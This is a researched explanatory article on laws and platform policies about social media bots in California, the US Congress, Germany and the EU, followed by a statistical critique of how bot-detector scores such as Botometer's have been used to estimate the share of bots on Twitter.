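The Assembly passed the bill by 64 votes to 14 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 32 to 7. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) counts an online account as a bot if it runs automatically and a person produces none, or almost none, of its activity. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the account's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user does this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

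California's law is narrower than most descriptions of it. EFF welcomed the signed law and described it as requiring a label on all bots used to influence a purchase or a vote. Hertzberg had told Eaves that people could say whatever they liked through a bot as long as the audience knew it was a computer. But the text covers only bots used with intent to deceive people about the content of a message as well as the bot's identity. An unlabelled bot that poses as a neighbour and posts accurate reasons to vote for a candidate arguably does not violate the law. A cyborg account, on which a person writes a good part of the posts, probably falls outside the law's definition of a bot.

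Read literally, the law's prohibition covers bots on small forums too, whatever legislators intended. It applies to communication "online", which the law defines as any public-facing website or application. The law separately defines an "online platform" as a site or application with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, and EFF praised this limit for sparing small businesses and community forums. But the section containing the prohibition never uses that term, which matters only in a clause stating that the law imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms.

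Consumers Union, the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, sent the legislature a letter on the day of the Assembly vote asking it to delay the bill and improve it. Consumers Union (2018) argued that the bill's definition of a bot missed the main problem, because the "considerable majority" of fraudulent operations were probably not fully automated. It said they were more like one person running 100 accounts as a full-time job, with software to help with liking and reposting. It wanted a law about artificial amplification, whether or not a program did it, and complained that the bill included no means of enforcement.

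The Russian operation supports this objection. Internet Research Agency staff wrote the posts for @TEN_GOP and "Jenn Abrams" themselves, so the enacted law would not have covered either account. It might have covered the agency's separate network of amplifier bots, if anyone could have proved the required intent. Devumi's followers are also a doubtful case, because an account that only follows somebody communicates almost no content that could deceive. Consumers Union did not question the alarm. It repeated the 60 million figure for Facebook and the claim that fake accounts had produced a significant share of debate tweets.

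### Feinstein's bill

On 25 June 2018, four days after the California bill lost its platform duty, Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced a federal bill that included such a duty. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Feinstein Bill Would Regulate Social Media Bots Designed to Influence U.S. Elections*, presented the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act as a response to Russian interference and mentioned the California bill as a model. According to Nextgov's *Feinstein bill bans bots* (2018), platforms would have to set up "a process to identify, assess and verify" bot activity and make users disclose bots on their profiles. The bill would also have banned candidates and parties from using bots, and restricted the use of bots in political advertising by corporations, unions and political action committees.

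The bill left the definition of a bot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and instructed it to define the term "broadly enough so that the definition is not limited to current technology". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Congress was leaving the hardest question to the agency, since automation ranges from scheduling a post to flooding a debate with nonsense. It also argued, much as EFF did, that no method of identifying bots is foolproof, so a platform that fears the FTC will remove more accounts than it should. Cato compared the ban on campaign bots to forbidding parties to use megaphones at rallies.

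The House version, the U.S. Congress' *Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), guarded against mistakes by requiring platforms to let human users demonstrate compliance. They could do so before the platform acted or "immediately following", so a platform could suspend a person first and hear the defence later. Unlike the California law, the bill had a strong enforcement mechanism, because the FTC could treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice.

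None of this became law. According to LegiScan's *Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2018* (2018), the original bill had no sponsor except Feinstein and died in the Senate Commerce Committee. She tried again in July 2019, and Representative Elissa Slotkin and three other Democrats introduced the House version that September. Both bills died in committee. The Bots Research Act of November 2018, which also died in committee, was the only one of these bills that aimed to find out how serious the problem was. According to LegiScan's *US HB7117*, it would have made the FTC assemble a group to examine how automated accounts affected elections and public debate.

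### Enforcement, and the chatbot laws since

California's law, SB 1001, specifies no enforcer and no penalty. Los Angeles litigator Richard Schwartz examined it in ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, an article for business trial lawyers published before the law took effect. California courts look for signs that legislators meant to let private people sue, and he found none in the bill's history. The only hint of who would enforce the law was an estimate that the state Department of Justice would spend "tens of thousands of dollars" on investigations and prosecutions. Schwartz thought this would pay for less than one full-time lawyer a year.

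A consumer cheated by a bot could sue for fraud or under older consumer protection statutes, and might cite SB 1001 in support. A voter would have more trouble, because it is hard to prove the harm from a misleading message about an election. No state enforcement of the law seems to have become widely known, though a quiet settlement could easily have gone unnoticed.

In 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson tried to strengthen California's bot law with AB 410, which would have required a bot to disclose its identity before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked about it. Operators who stayed silent could no longer have relied on the law's narrow intent test. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410* (2025), the bill would also have created a civil penalty, which the committee's staff expected to bring new cases and potentially significant costs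 for the courts. The Assembly had passed the bill by 77 votes to 2. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that the Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025, and it went no further.

Legislators have had more success with chatbots, which talk with people in private conversations. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must give notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. A person can sue for at least $1,000 in damages. Operators also need a protocol for mental health crises and special protections for minors, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

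The test in SB 243 concerns what the user would believe, so nobody has to prove what the operator intended. Compliance is also simpler because a company that offers a chatbot knows it is software, while a platform looking for bots has to identify them among millions of strangers' accounts.

On 28 September 2026, eight years after Brown signed SB 1001, the governor approved a further law on customer service chatbots. The summary of California's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026) still describes the 2018 prohibition as existing law. Other states have followed with their own chatbot bills, and the law firm Baker Botts counted 78. An executive order of December 2025 directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and in February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's legislators that their AI transparency bill was "unfixable".

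## Rules in Germany, the European Union and on the platforms

German politicians took up the issue of social bots more than a year before Hertzberg introduced his bill in California. In 2017 their own advisers judged a labelling law unsuitable for the time being, but in 2020 the German states agreed on one. The European Union began with voluntary promises from platforms and later tied them to a binding law. Twitter and Facebook acted mainly on internal records that outsiders could not check. By 2020 both companies focused less on whether software ran an account than on whether its owner was deceiving people.

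### The advice to the German parliament

Janetzko (2017) dated the start of the German debate to September 2016, when the Munich political scientist Simon Hegelich published a paper on "opinion robots". Merkel warned about social bots on 15 October, and Google searches for the term rose steeply from the next day. According to Kaiser in *Fake News und Social Bots im Bundestagswahlkampf*, all the parties then in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, ruled out using bots in the 2017 election campaign. The far-right AfD was not among them, since it won its first seats in that election. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, argued that the constitution already forbids parties to use bots and obliges the state to protect fair competition between them.

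Parliament's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) commissioned a study of the risk. For the study, Kind, Jetzke and colleagues (2017) interviewed 25 experts in late 2016. At a public hearing on 26 January 2017, 19 experts discussed the interim findings. TAB could not persuade Facebook or Twitter to give interviews, but Facebook answered questions in writing that February.

Kind and colleagues found that experts, journals and newspapers kept citing the same three cases: the protests in Ukraine, the Brexit campaign and the US election. Kind and colleagues themselves repeated the counts from these cases with little scrutiny. They cited Bessi and Ferrara's estimate that 400,000 bots had written 3.8 million election tweets, without mentioning that it was an extrapolation. They also attributed about 1.7 million tweets during one television debate to bots, apparently including tweets by people,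 as Sophos News had. Like Ferrara, they presented BotOrNot's AUC of 0.95 as 95 percent accuracy.

The interviewed experts guessed even higher. Some thought that 62 to 80 million Twitter profiles (20 to 25 percent) might be social bots, and Hegelich assumed there were 100 million active bots worldwide. Kind and colleagues called such figures rough estimates and gave no method for them.

The experts at the hearing agreed that bots demonstrably existed but that nobody had clearly shown how they affected public opinion. Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, thought the subject overblown and compared bots to spam. According to one calculation at the hearing, if bots changed the votes of 5 percent of Germany's roughly 4 million Twitter users, that would be 200,000 people, well under 1 percent of the population. Others answered that politicians and journalists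 used Twitter heavily and could spread what they saw there. That June, TAB's *Horizon-Scanning* (2017) described the effects as hardly known, let alone proven.

The experts disagreed about whether bots should have to be labelled. Doubters pointed out that people who use bots to deceive won't label them. The networks would have to do it, and none could yet recognise bots reliably. Labels on some bots might also make readers trust the unlabelled ones. Enforcement would be hard too, as Facebook's real-name rule had shown, and searching for bots could require monitoring people who had a right to stay anonymous.

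In their English summary, Kind and colleagues called compulsory labelling "rather unsuitable" at that point. They recommended teaching people how social media work, urging journalists not to rely on retweet numbers, and pressing the platforms for voluntary commitments. The advisers doubted that anyone could identify bots well enough to enforce a labelling law, but they accepted some very high bot counts without applying the same doubt.

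### The labelling duty in the media treaty

In November 2018, while Germans were arguing about a United Nations agreement on migration, the Bundesrat, which represents the German state governments, demanded an immediate labelling duty for social bots. In December a Berlin company, Botswatch, claimed that social bots had written 28 percent of the tweets about the agreement. Gallwitz and Kreil, in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* (2019), reported that the company would not describe the bots it had found, citing data privacy. Botswatch's figure came too late to have prompted the Bundesrat's demand, but it kept the subject in the news, as did an academic estimate that bots made up about a tenth of the German parties' Twitter followers.

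Germany's sixteen states regulate the media, and all of them had to agree on a treaty. Their heads of government signed the Medienstaatsvertrag (state media treaty) between 14 and 28 April 2020, and it took effect that November.

Two months before the treaty was signed, Gallwitz (2020) reported that he had searched for more than a year without finding one account that met TAB's definition of a social bot. He had asked researchers for examples and appealed publicly on Twitter. *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“* was apparently written for the Bundestag's inquiry commission on artificial intelligence, a federal body, whereas the states were writing the treaty.

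Gesetze Bayern's *§ 18 Informationspflichten und Auskunftsrechte*, from Bavaria's legal database, has the wording. Section 18(3) applies to "Anbieter von Telemedien in sozialen Netzwerken", providers of online services on social networks, which in practice means whoever runs the account. It has three sentences, which amount to the following:

1. The provider must make automation recognisable when a computer program has automatically created a post or message, if the account looks from the outside as though it exists for a natural person to use.
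2. A clearly legible notice must stand beside or before the post. It must tell readers that a program controlling the account created and sent the post automatically.
3. A program also "creates" a post if it automatically sends text that somebody wrote in advance.

A second provision, section 93(4), requires social networks to ensure that such posts carry the label. Networks with fewer than a million users a month in Germany are exempt.

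The states chose not to ban social bots, because people can use them for good or bad purposes. They justified the labelling requirement by bots' potential to influence individual and public opinion. They did not base it on a bot count, and they did not use platform data, since the platforms had shared very little.

The German duty is much broader than California's. It applies even without intent to deceive, and to posts unrelated to a sale or an election. One automated post on a person's account is enough in Germany, while California's law applies only if software does all or nearly all of the posting. The British volunteers who let campaign software post from their own profiles in 2017 would have needed labels under the German rule. A news agency's feed would not, because nobody would take it for a private person's account. The Russian persona "Jenn Abrams" falls outside the duty because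 an employee wrote her posts, and so does a bought follower that never posts.

In his statement, Gallwitz used the case of Daniel Schwerd, a former member of the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, to show how far the duty reaches. Schwerd used a web service to post links to parliamentary news and to a satirical magazine under his own name. Gallwitz did not consider this a social bot, because the software never interacted with other users, but Schwerd would probably have to label each link under section 18(3).

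The Hans Bredow Institute, a media research centre in Hamburg, criticised this breadth in a consultation on how to apply the treaty. It noted that the duty would cover even a tweet that software sends to announce the user's new Facebook post. The treaty also leaves "social network" undefined and prescribes the same notice for a single automated post as for a fully automated account. On a service with a character limit, a literal version of the notice would leave hardly any room for the message. The institute recommended a few short standard terms, perhaps with an electronic tag that other software could read and display.

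The media authorities of the individual states supervise the treaty. The Freie Hansestadt Bremen ratified it through the *Gesetz zum Staatsvertrag zur Modernisierung der Medienordnung in Deutschland* (2020), which made its media authority responsible for the treaty's fines, including the new ones. No fine for an unlabelled bot seems to have become widely known. This is probably because, as the experts said in 2017, honest users of automation have little to hide and an authority would first have to find the others. Many operators are also abroad.

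### The European Union's codes

In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, called on platforms to mark bots so clearly that nobody could confuse them with people. That October, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation, whose commitments on bots were looser. The companies promised to adopt clear policies on identity and the misuse of automated bots, enforce them in the EU, and publish rules on which uses of automation they did not allow. Each company decided for itself what counted as misuse. The commitments contain no estimate of the number of bots and no test for recognising one.

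The companies measured their own compliance, and in June 2019 the Commission published the results they had reported around the European elections. Facebook had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of the year, and Twitter had challenged nearly 77 million accounts as spam or fake. These totals show little about how many bots European voters encountered, because they are worldwide and Facebook blocked most of the fake accounts within minutes of registration. In its 2020 assessment the Commission criticised the lack of common definitions and of data that would let outsiders evaluate the companies' work.

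The strengthened Code of June 2022 lists "bot-driven amplification" among the manipulative practices that signatories agree to act against, along with others such as fake accounts, impersonation, the purchase of fake engagement, and leaks of hacked material. To describe manipulators' methods, the Code refers to AMITT, a catalogue of disinformation tactics that researchers modelled on similar catalogues in computer security. AMITT helps platforms classify campaigns but doesn't estimate how common bots are. Signatories must report how often they encounter such practices, so these figures again come from the companies.

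Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the Code in May 2023. Since 1 July 2025 the Code has been a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It is still voluntary, but the DSA obliges platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks. The factors to consider include "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". Following the Code is one way for a large platform to show that it has met this duty, and independent auditors check whether signatories keep their commitments. Large platforms that do not sign must reduce the same risks by other means.

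### Article 50 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a disclosure duty that resembles a bot law. Under Article 50(1), companies that provide an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it to tell them they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the police use to detect or investigate crime. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

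This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, but the delay within Article 50 concerned a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

Most of the bots that alarmed people in 2016 would fall outside Article 50(1). A script that retweets every post with a certain hashtag follows rules that a person wrote, and the Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to cover such software. The duty also applies to the system's provider, whereas the German one applies to whoever runs the account. When a person posts a chatbot's text by hand, readers are not interacting directly with AI, but Article 50(4) may apply instead. It requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility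 for it.

The Act bases these rules on the risk that AI systems will impersonate or deceive people. That reasoning would hold even if Twitter had had no bots, so later doubts about the Oxford and Indiana bot counts do not affect it.

### Twitter's measures in 2018

American politicians pressed the platforms directly, instructing them, as Gorwa and Guilbeault described it, to crack down on malicious bots. In September 2017 Twitter gave congressional committees data on about 200 accounts that Russian actors might have used, according to BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Bots Are Trying To Influence You*. Twitter had matched 22 accounts from a list that Facebook shared and found the rest by following links between accounts. By January 2018 the list had grown to include the roughly 3,800 Internet Research Agency accounts, and four measures followed that year.

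| Month, 2018 | What Twitter did | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| January | Notified people in the US who had followed, liked or retweeted the Russian accounts, about 1.4 million by the end of the month | Its list of Russian-linked accounts and its records of who had interacted with them |
| February | Banned the use of software to post the same text from several accounts at once, or to make several accounts like, retweet or follow together | Its experience of how spam networks behave |
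| May | Challenged 9.9 million suspicious accounts a week | Its internal detection systems |
| July | Stopped counting locked accounts as followers | Its records of sudden changes in accounts' behaviour |

Academic bot counts were part of the political pressure, but none of these measures required a bot count, and the January notices did not depend on automation.

Twitter's February rule still allowed most automation, such as scheduling posts or running a bot that published headlines, and made an exception for services such as earthquake warnings. It targeted individuals posing as many people, much like the rule against artificial amplification that Consumers Union wanted California to adopt that August.

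The May figure counts challenges, in which Twitter asked an account's owner, for example, to confirm a phone number or pass a test that is hard for software. Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* (2018) quoted the company's description of these accounts as "potentially spammy or automated". The weekly number had been 3.2 million the previous September and 6.4 million in December. The number of bots is unlikely to have tripled in eight months. Twitter was probably looking harder, and Techdirt suggested that companies had hesitated to act until the Russian operation became public because they feared reducing their advertising figures. The count therefore measures Twitter's effort, and it includes people who passed the challenge.

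Most users lost four followers or fewer when Twitter removed locked accounts from follower counts in July 2018, though celebrities lost many more. Twitter had locked the accounts because their behaviour had changed suddenly. It explained that real people had opened most of them, but it could not confirm that those people were still in control. News reports nevertheless tended to describe the change as a purge of fakes. The New York Times investigation of Devumi, a company that sold followers, had appeared less than six months earlier and probably influenced the decision more than any academic estimate did.

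### From automation to inauthentic behaviour

Facebook reached its position earlier, because it had fewer bots and had always required people to use their real identities. In written answers to TAB in February 2017, the company said it removed both false accounts and deceptive bots as breaches of its terms, and used machine learning to find suspicious patterns of likes. That April its security team published a paper on what it called information operations, having found that coordinated people, not automated processes, did most of the false amplification in such campaigns.

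A ban on bots would therefore have missed most of what worried Facebook. In December 2018 its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, explained the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which the company had begun to use. It applies when groups of people or Pages work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing, regardless of whether their posts are true or automated. In October 2019 Facebook added a separate category for operations run by foreign actors or governments.

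This approach spares a platform's employees from deciding which opinions are acceptable, and it lets useful automation continue. The company can also use its private sign-in and device records, though this makes its decisions hard for outsiders to check. Twitter partly addressed this problem in October 2018 by publishing the posts of the Russian accounts and of a set linked to Iran, so that researchers could study what it had removed.

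Yoel Roth and Nick Pickles set out Twitter's case against outside bot counts in *Bot or not* (2020), a post on the company's blog. Social Media Today identified Roth as the company's head of integrity and Pickles as its director of global public policy strategy. They defined a bot as an automated account, "nothing more or less", and argued that Twitter should judge the whole behaviour of an account. What they called platform manipulation might or might not involve automation. They objected that Botometer and another tool, Bot Sentinel, both began with a person looking at an account's public details and deciding what made it a bot.

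They gave good examples of how real people can be mistaken for bots. Twitter itself assigned usernames ending in a string of digits when a new user's first choice was taken. An activist or dissident may have sound reasons not to show a photograph. Somebody who posts 100 times a day about the Super Bowl may just love football, and friends who tweet together about the environment may be campaigning.

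The post was only partly right about Botometer, though. Student volunteers had labelled some of the training accounts from their public profiles, but the original bots came from honeypots. Roth and Pickles also complained that such research was "rarely peer-reviewed", which was true of Oxford's election memos but not of the main Botometer papers. Botometer and Bot Sentinel also measured different things. According to Gallwitz, Bot Sentinel's small print described a search for people who behaved like trolls.

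The two men also warned that politicians were using "bot" to discredit people who disagreed with them. Gallwitz had collected a German example that February. The Social Democrats in North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament announced on Twitter that the AfD was attacking them with fake bots with pictures of dogs. Gallwitz found one critical comment on Facebook, from a woman whose profile picture showed a dog, and nothing on Twitter.

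Twitter, which had an interest in low counts, put the share of fake and spam accounts below 5 percent, according to Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022). Roth and Pickles wrote that the company suspended millions of automated or spammy accounts every month before anyone saw their posts, but outsiders could not check how many it missed. Their argument shows that a detector using public data can mistake people for bots, but not that there were few bots.

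Roth and Pickles opposed calls to label bots, partly because mistakes would affect real people. Yet two months earlier Twitter had begun asking developers to state in a bot's profile that it was a bot and who ran it. This relied on developers, who know which of their accounts are bots, rather than on guesses by the platform. In 2021 Twitter reported that the greatest concern of its daily users, according to an internal survey in four countries, was too many bots or fake accounts. That September it began testing a label that owners of automated accounts could choose to display.

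## Why counting accounts above a bot score can mislead

Twitter complained in 2020 that detectors misjudged individual accounts. In 2022 Gallwitz and Kreil argued that the usual way of estimating the share of bots from bot scores would be unsound even if the scores were fairly good. In most published counts, researchers collected accounts that had tweeted on a topic, got a Botometer score for each, chose a threshold, and reported the share of accounts above it as the share of bots.

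### The circularity argument

Their argument runs as follows:

1. The scores of bots and people overlap. Some people score high and some bots score low.
2. Where scores overlap, the threshold that causes the fewest mistakes depends on how common bots are. If bots are rare, most accounts with a middling score belong to people, and the threshold should be high.
3. Anyone who picks a threshold therefore assumes a prevalence, knowingly or not.
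4. Prevalence is what the researcher wanted to measure, so the count partly returns the researcher's own guess.

The scores of people and bots overlap. Varol and colleagues found that their detector's scores clustered around 0.1 for people and 0.9 for the old honeypot bots, but around 0.6 for newer accounts that volunteers had labelled as bots. The detector matched the volunteers' labels for more than 90 percent of accounts scoring below 0.4, but for only 60 to 80 percent of those between 0.4 and 0.8.

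The middle steps follow from the Bayes decision rule, which minimises the number of mistakes. Under this rule, a classifier should call an account a bot if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

The rule counts an account as a bot when B / H > (1 − p) / p, where p is the share of bots in the population, B is how often bots look like this account, and H is how often people do. If half of all accounts are bots, the account need only look slightly more typical of bots than of people. If 15 percent are bots, it must look more than about 5.7 times as typical of bots, and if 5 percent are, more than 19 times. Two researchers can therefore apply the rule correctly and still classify the same account differently if they use different values of p.

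Gallwitz and Kreil applied different thresholds to the bot scores of 521,991 Twitter accounts that followed German political parties in May 2019. The share counted as bots was 67 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 51.8 percent at 0.76. They concluded that researchers could produce almost any figure between 0 and 100 percent by moving the threshold.

The number of accounts above a bot score depends on which accounts are scored as well as on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 67 percent of the party followers but only 3.8 percent of about five million accounts in a study of tweets about vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave high scores to accounts that had tweeted only once or had long been inactive. The party followers included many such accounts, while everyone in the vaccine study had tweeted on the topic. The gap therefore probably has more to do with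 how much people tweeted than with automation.

### The assumed 50 percent and the assumed 15 percent

A Botometer score of 0.3 meant that 30 percent of the tool's decision trees had classified the account as a bot, but many users read it as a 30 percent chance that the account was a bot. In version 3, released in May 2018, the developers tried to fix this by calibrating the scores. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of their training accounts (a technique called Platt scaling), so that about 80 percent of the training accounts with a score of 0.8 would be bots. Calibration keeps accounts in the same order, so it does not make the detector better at telling bots from people.

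A calibrated bot score gives the probability that an account is a bot only in a population with the same mix of bots and humans as the training data. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* describes that mix as roughly half bots and half humans, although the collections it lists contain 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans, which is closer to two thirds bots. If the mix was half and half, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a threshold of t suits a population in which the share of bots is 1 − t. The common threshold of 0.5 therefore suits a Twitter that is half bots, far above the developers' own upper estimate of 15 percent. A threshold of 0.76 suits a population with 24 percent bots, and the 15 percent estimate calls for a threshold of 0.85.

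Calibration may also have changed what a given threshold meant. Keller and Klinger, whose study Gallwitz and Kreil were repeating, had used 0.76 on the parties' followers during the 2017 campaign and counted 9.9 percent as bots, compared with 51.8 percent in 2019. Raw scores mostly fell near the middle of the scale, so few accounts reached 0.76. Calibrated scores are spread much more evenly. If Keller and Klinger worked with raw scores, part of the apparent fivefold increase came from the new scale.

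The developers acknowledged in 2019 that anyone who ignores how rare bots are will overestimate their number. Their remedy was a second figure, the complete automation probability (CAP), which they calculate with Bayes' theorem:

CAP = (p × B) / (p × B + (1 − p) × H)

B and H now stand for how often bots and people in the training data get the account's score, and p, the assumed share of bots, is fixed at 0.15. Suppose an account has a score of 0.8, calibrated for equal numbers of bots and people. That score is four times as common among bots as among people. The account's CAP is (0.15 × 4) / (0.15 × 4 + 0.85), or about 41 percent, so it is more likely to belong to a person. If only 5 percent of accounts were bots, the probability would be about 17 percent.

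The CAP is a sensible guide to a single account if the share of accounts it assumes are bots, 0.15, is about right. The developers took that figure from the top of the range Varol and colleagues published in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil objected that Varol's team had used an earlier version of Botometer and had not checked the flagged accounts by hand.

The team's threshold raises a bigger problem. The team chose the one that worked best on the accounts the volunteers had labelled, about a third of which (826 of 2,573) were bots because the team had sampled every score band equally. In a population where one account in ten is a bot, such a threshold is too low and flags too many people as bots. Varol and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. The figure that Botometer uses to correct for the rarity of bots may therefore be too high, because the threshold behind it was not adjusted for that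 rarity.

In *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022), Varol defended the 9 to 15 percent range with new estimates from BotometerLite, a faster version of the tool. But BotometerLite's training data include the same volunteers' labels, so its estimates are not an independent check on that range.

### What the error rates do to a count of 15 percent

Flagged accounts are of two kinds: bots that the detector caught, and people whom it flagged by mistake. Writing this out gives

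flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when a medical test is imperfect. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024), a paper on estimating proportions with ready-made classifiers such as Botometer, lists it as "adjusted classify and count" and calls the uncorrected count naive.

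If a detector flags 15 percent of accounts and catches 89 percent of bots, estimating the share of accounts that are bots also requires knowing how often it flags people.

| False positive rate | True share of bots | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 89% |
| 5% | 12% | 71% |
| 10% | 6% | 38% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% |

In a sample of 1,000 accounts with about 63 bots and 937 people, a detector with a 10 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag 94 people. If it also caught 56 of the bots, it would flag 150 accounts in total, most of them human. This happens because people outnumber bots by so much that even a modest error rate among people produces more flags than the bots do.

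The 89 percent comes from Varol and colleagues. Measured against the volunteers' labels, their detector missed 11 percent of the bots and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the humans. Applying the formula with these error rates to their upper estimate of 15 percent gives a true bot share of zero.

This does not mean that Twitter had no bots. The team had measured those error rates on the sample with 300 accounts from each band of scores. Most people on Twitter have low scores, so the sample contained far too many of the unusual people who look like bots. To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 accounts score low, 100 of them bots, and that the other 1,000 score high, half of them bots. The detector flags the high scorers, so it wrongly flags 500 of 9,400 people, or 5 percent. In a sample of 500 accounts from each group, about 250 of the 744 people have high scores, so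 the false positive rate appears to be 34 percent. The detection rate also rises, from 83 to 98 percent. Wu and Resnick warn against carrying over figures from a sample of this kind.

The real false positive rate among the 14 million accounts was therefore probably well below 15 percent. It could not have been much higher than that, since the detector flagged no more than 15 percent of all accounts. But a rate of 2 percent would mean that 15 percent of Twitter accounts were bots, while a rate of 10 percent would mean that 6 percent were, and the team published no rate for the whole population. The correction shows that the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

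The team did adjust one accuracy figure for the makeup of the population. With each score band weighted by its true size, the version trained on honeypot bots agreed with the volunteers on 86 percent of accounts. But if 9 to 15 percent of accounts were bots, calling every account human would have been right 85 to 91 percent of the time. The detector misclassified 14 accounts in every 100, about as many as the bots it was supposed to count. False alarms and missed bots partly cancel out in a total, so the estimated number of bots could still be close to the true one, but the accuracy figure doesn't show whether it is.

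The same reasoning applies to the estimate that bots wrote a fifth of the conversation about the 2016 election. Bessi and Ferrara's detector flagged 14.4 percent of the 50,000 busiest accounts. If it caught 89 percent of the bots and wrongly flagged one in ten of the humans among them, fewer than 6 percent of those accounts were bots. Nobody had measured how often it wrongly flagged people this active, and Varol and colleagues had found that it tended to flag unusually active users.

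### Several thresholds, or none

For a study of links shared on Twitter, the Pew Research Center set its bot-score threshold at 0.43 to limit both missed bots and people wrongly flagged as bots, and noted that which mistake is worse depends on the purpose. Choosing a threshold this way is better than using 0.5 by default, but a threshold that balances the two errors in one set of accounts may not do so in another.

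The Botometer team's advice has become more cautious. In 2019 the developers still called the threshold approach "useful for scientists counting bots in a collection". Their guide for social scientists, *Botometer 101* (2022), recommends labelling some accounts by hand to validate a threshold, and repeating the analysis with several thresholds. It gives an example where thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 lead to opposite results. In a later handbook chapter, *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024) described an arbitrary threshold as "problematic" because bots may mix automated and manual behaviour, which is not the critics' reason. To study a new kind of account accurately, they thought it best to label a batch of accounts from that setting and train a detector on it.

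Trying several thresholds can expose a weak result, as the team's example shows, but it is less useful for confirming a sound one. If a detector mistakes retired people who retweet all day for bots, it will flag them as bots at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.7.

The team also suggests comparing the whole distribution of scores in two groups, such as the accounts under study and a baseline, instead of using a threshold. Cresci and colleagues likewise prefer continuous scores to labeling accounts as bot or human. A comparison requires no assumption about how common bots are, but the detector must make the same mistakes in both groups. A group with many dormant accounts will look more automated than one without them.

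### Estimating the share directly

A researcher who wants a percentage doesn't have to decide about each account. Wu and Resnick describe a procedure that uses the detector only to organise the work:

1. Score every account in the population.
2. Draw a sample from every band of scores, and find out by other means which of these accounts are bots.
3. Work out the share of bots in each band.
4. Multiply each share by the number of accounts in the band, and add up the results.

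Labeling a sample avoids this circularity, because the estimated share of bots comes from the labels and not from the threshold. Wu and Resnick tested the idea on simulated data in which exactly 20 percent of items were positive, standing in for bots. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave estimates of about 40 percent with a strong classifier and 35 percent with a weak one. With labels for up to 2,000 of the 20,000 items, the estimates were 20.4 and 19.7 percent, respectively.

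Varol and colleagues had scores for the whole population and labels from every score band, but they used the labels to train a detector and tune its threshold.

Reusing the labels on a new population is harder. One method, the mixture model, finds the blend of typical bot and human scores that best matches the new population's scores. It needs no guess about prevalence, but it assumes that each group's scores are distributed the same way in both populations. Another method assumes that an account with a given score is equally likely to be a bot in both populations. In a simulation with a true bot share of 60 percent and a weak classifier, the method with the right assumption estimated 60.5 percent and the other 23.9 percent. With a strong classifier, the method with the wrong assumption came much closer, at 52.6 percent. Neither assumption looks safe for bots, because the honeypot spammers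 and the newer bots had quite different scores, and people's scores depended on how much they tweeted.

Tan, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *BotPercent*, tried to solve the problem by combining many detectors, calibrating each one and training them on nine public collections with 1.2 million accounts. They tested the system on communities of 5,000 accounts in which they had set the share of bots anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. Existing detectors gave estimates that were far too high or far too low, while BotPercent's stayed close to the true share. This is good evidence that ordinary detectors estimate percentages poorly, but weaker evidence that BotPercent estimates them well, because the "true" shares rest on labels from a collection that was also among its training data. BotPercent also still sorts each account into bot or human and counts the bots, though with better-calibrated scores.

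Cresci and colleagues point out that some methods look for groups of accounts acting together and don't need examples labelled in advance. The circularity argument doesn't apply to these methods, and they can identify particular networks convincingly. But they find only the kinds of coordination they look for, so they don't show what share of a platform's accounts are bots. Two of Botometer's developers, Yang and Menczer (2022), wrote that estimating this share had become very difficult, and that even a precise figure would do little to solve problems such as misinformation, which involve many human users.

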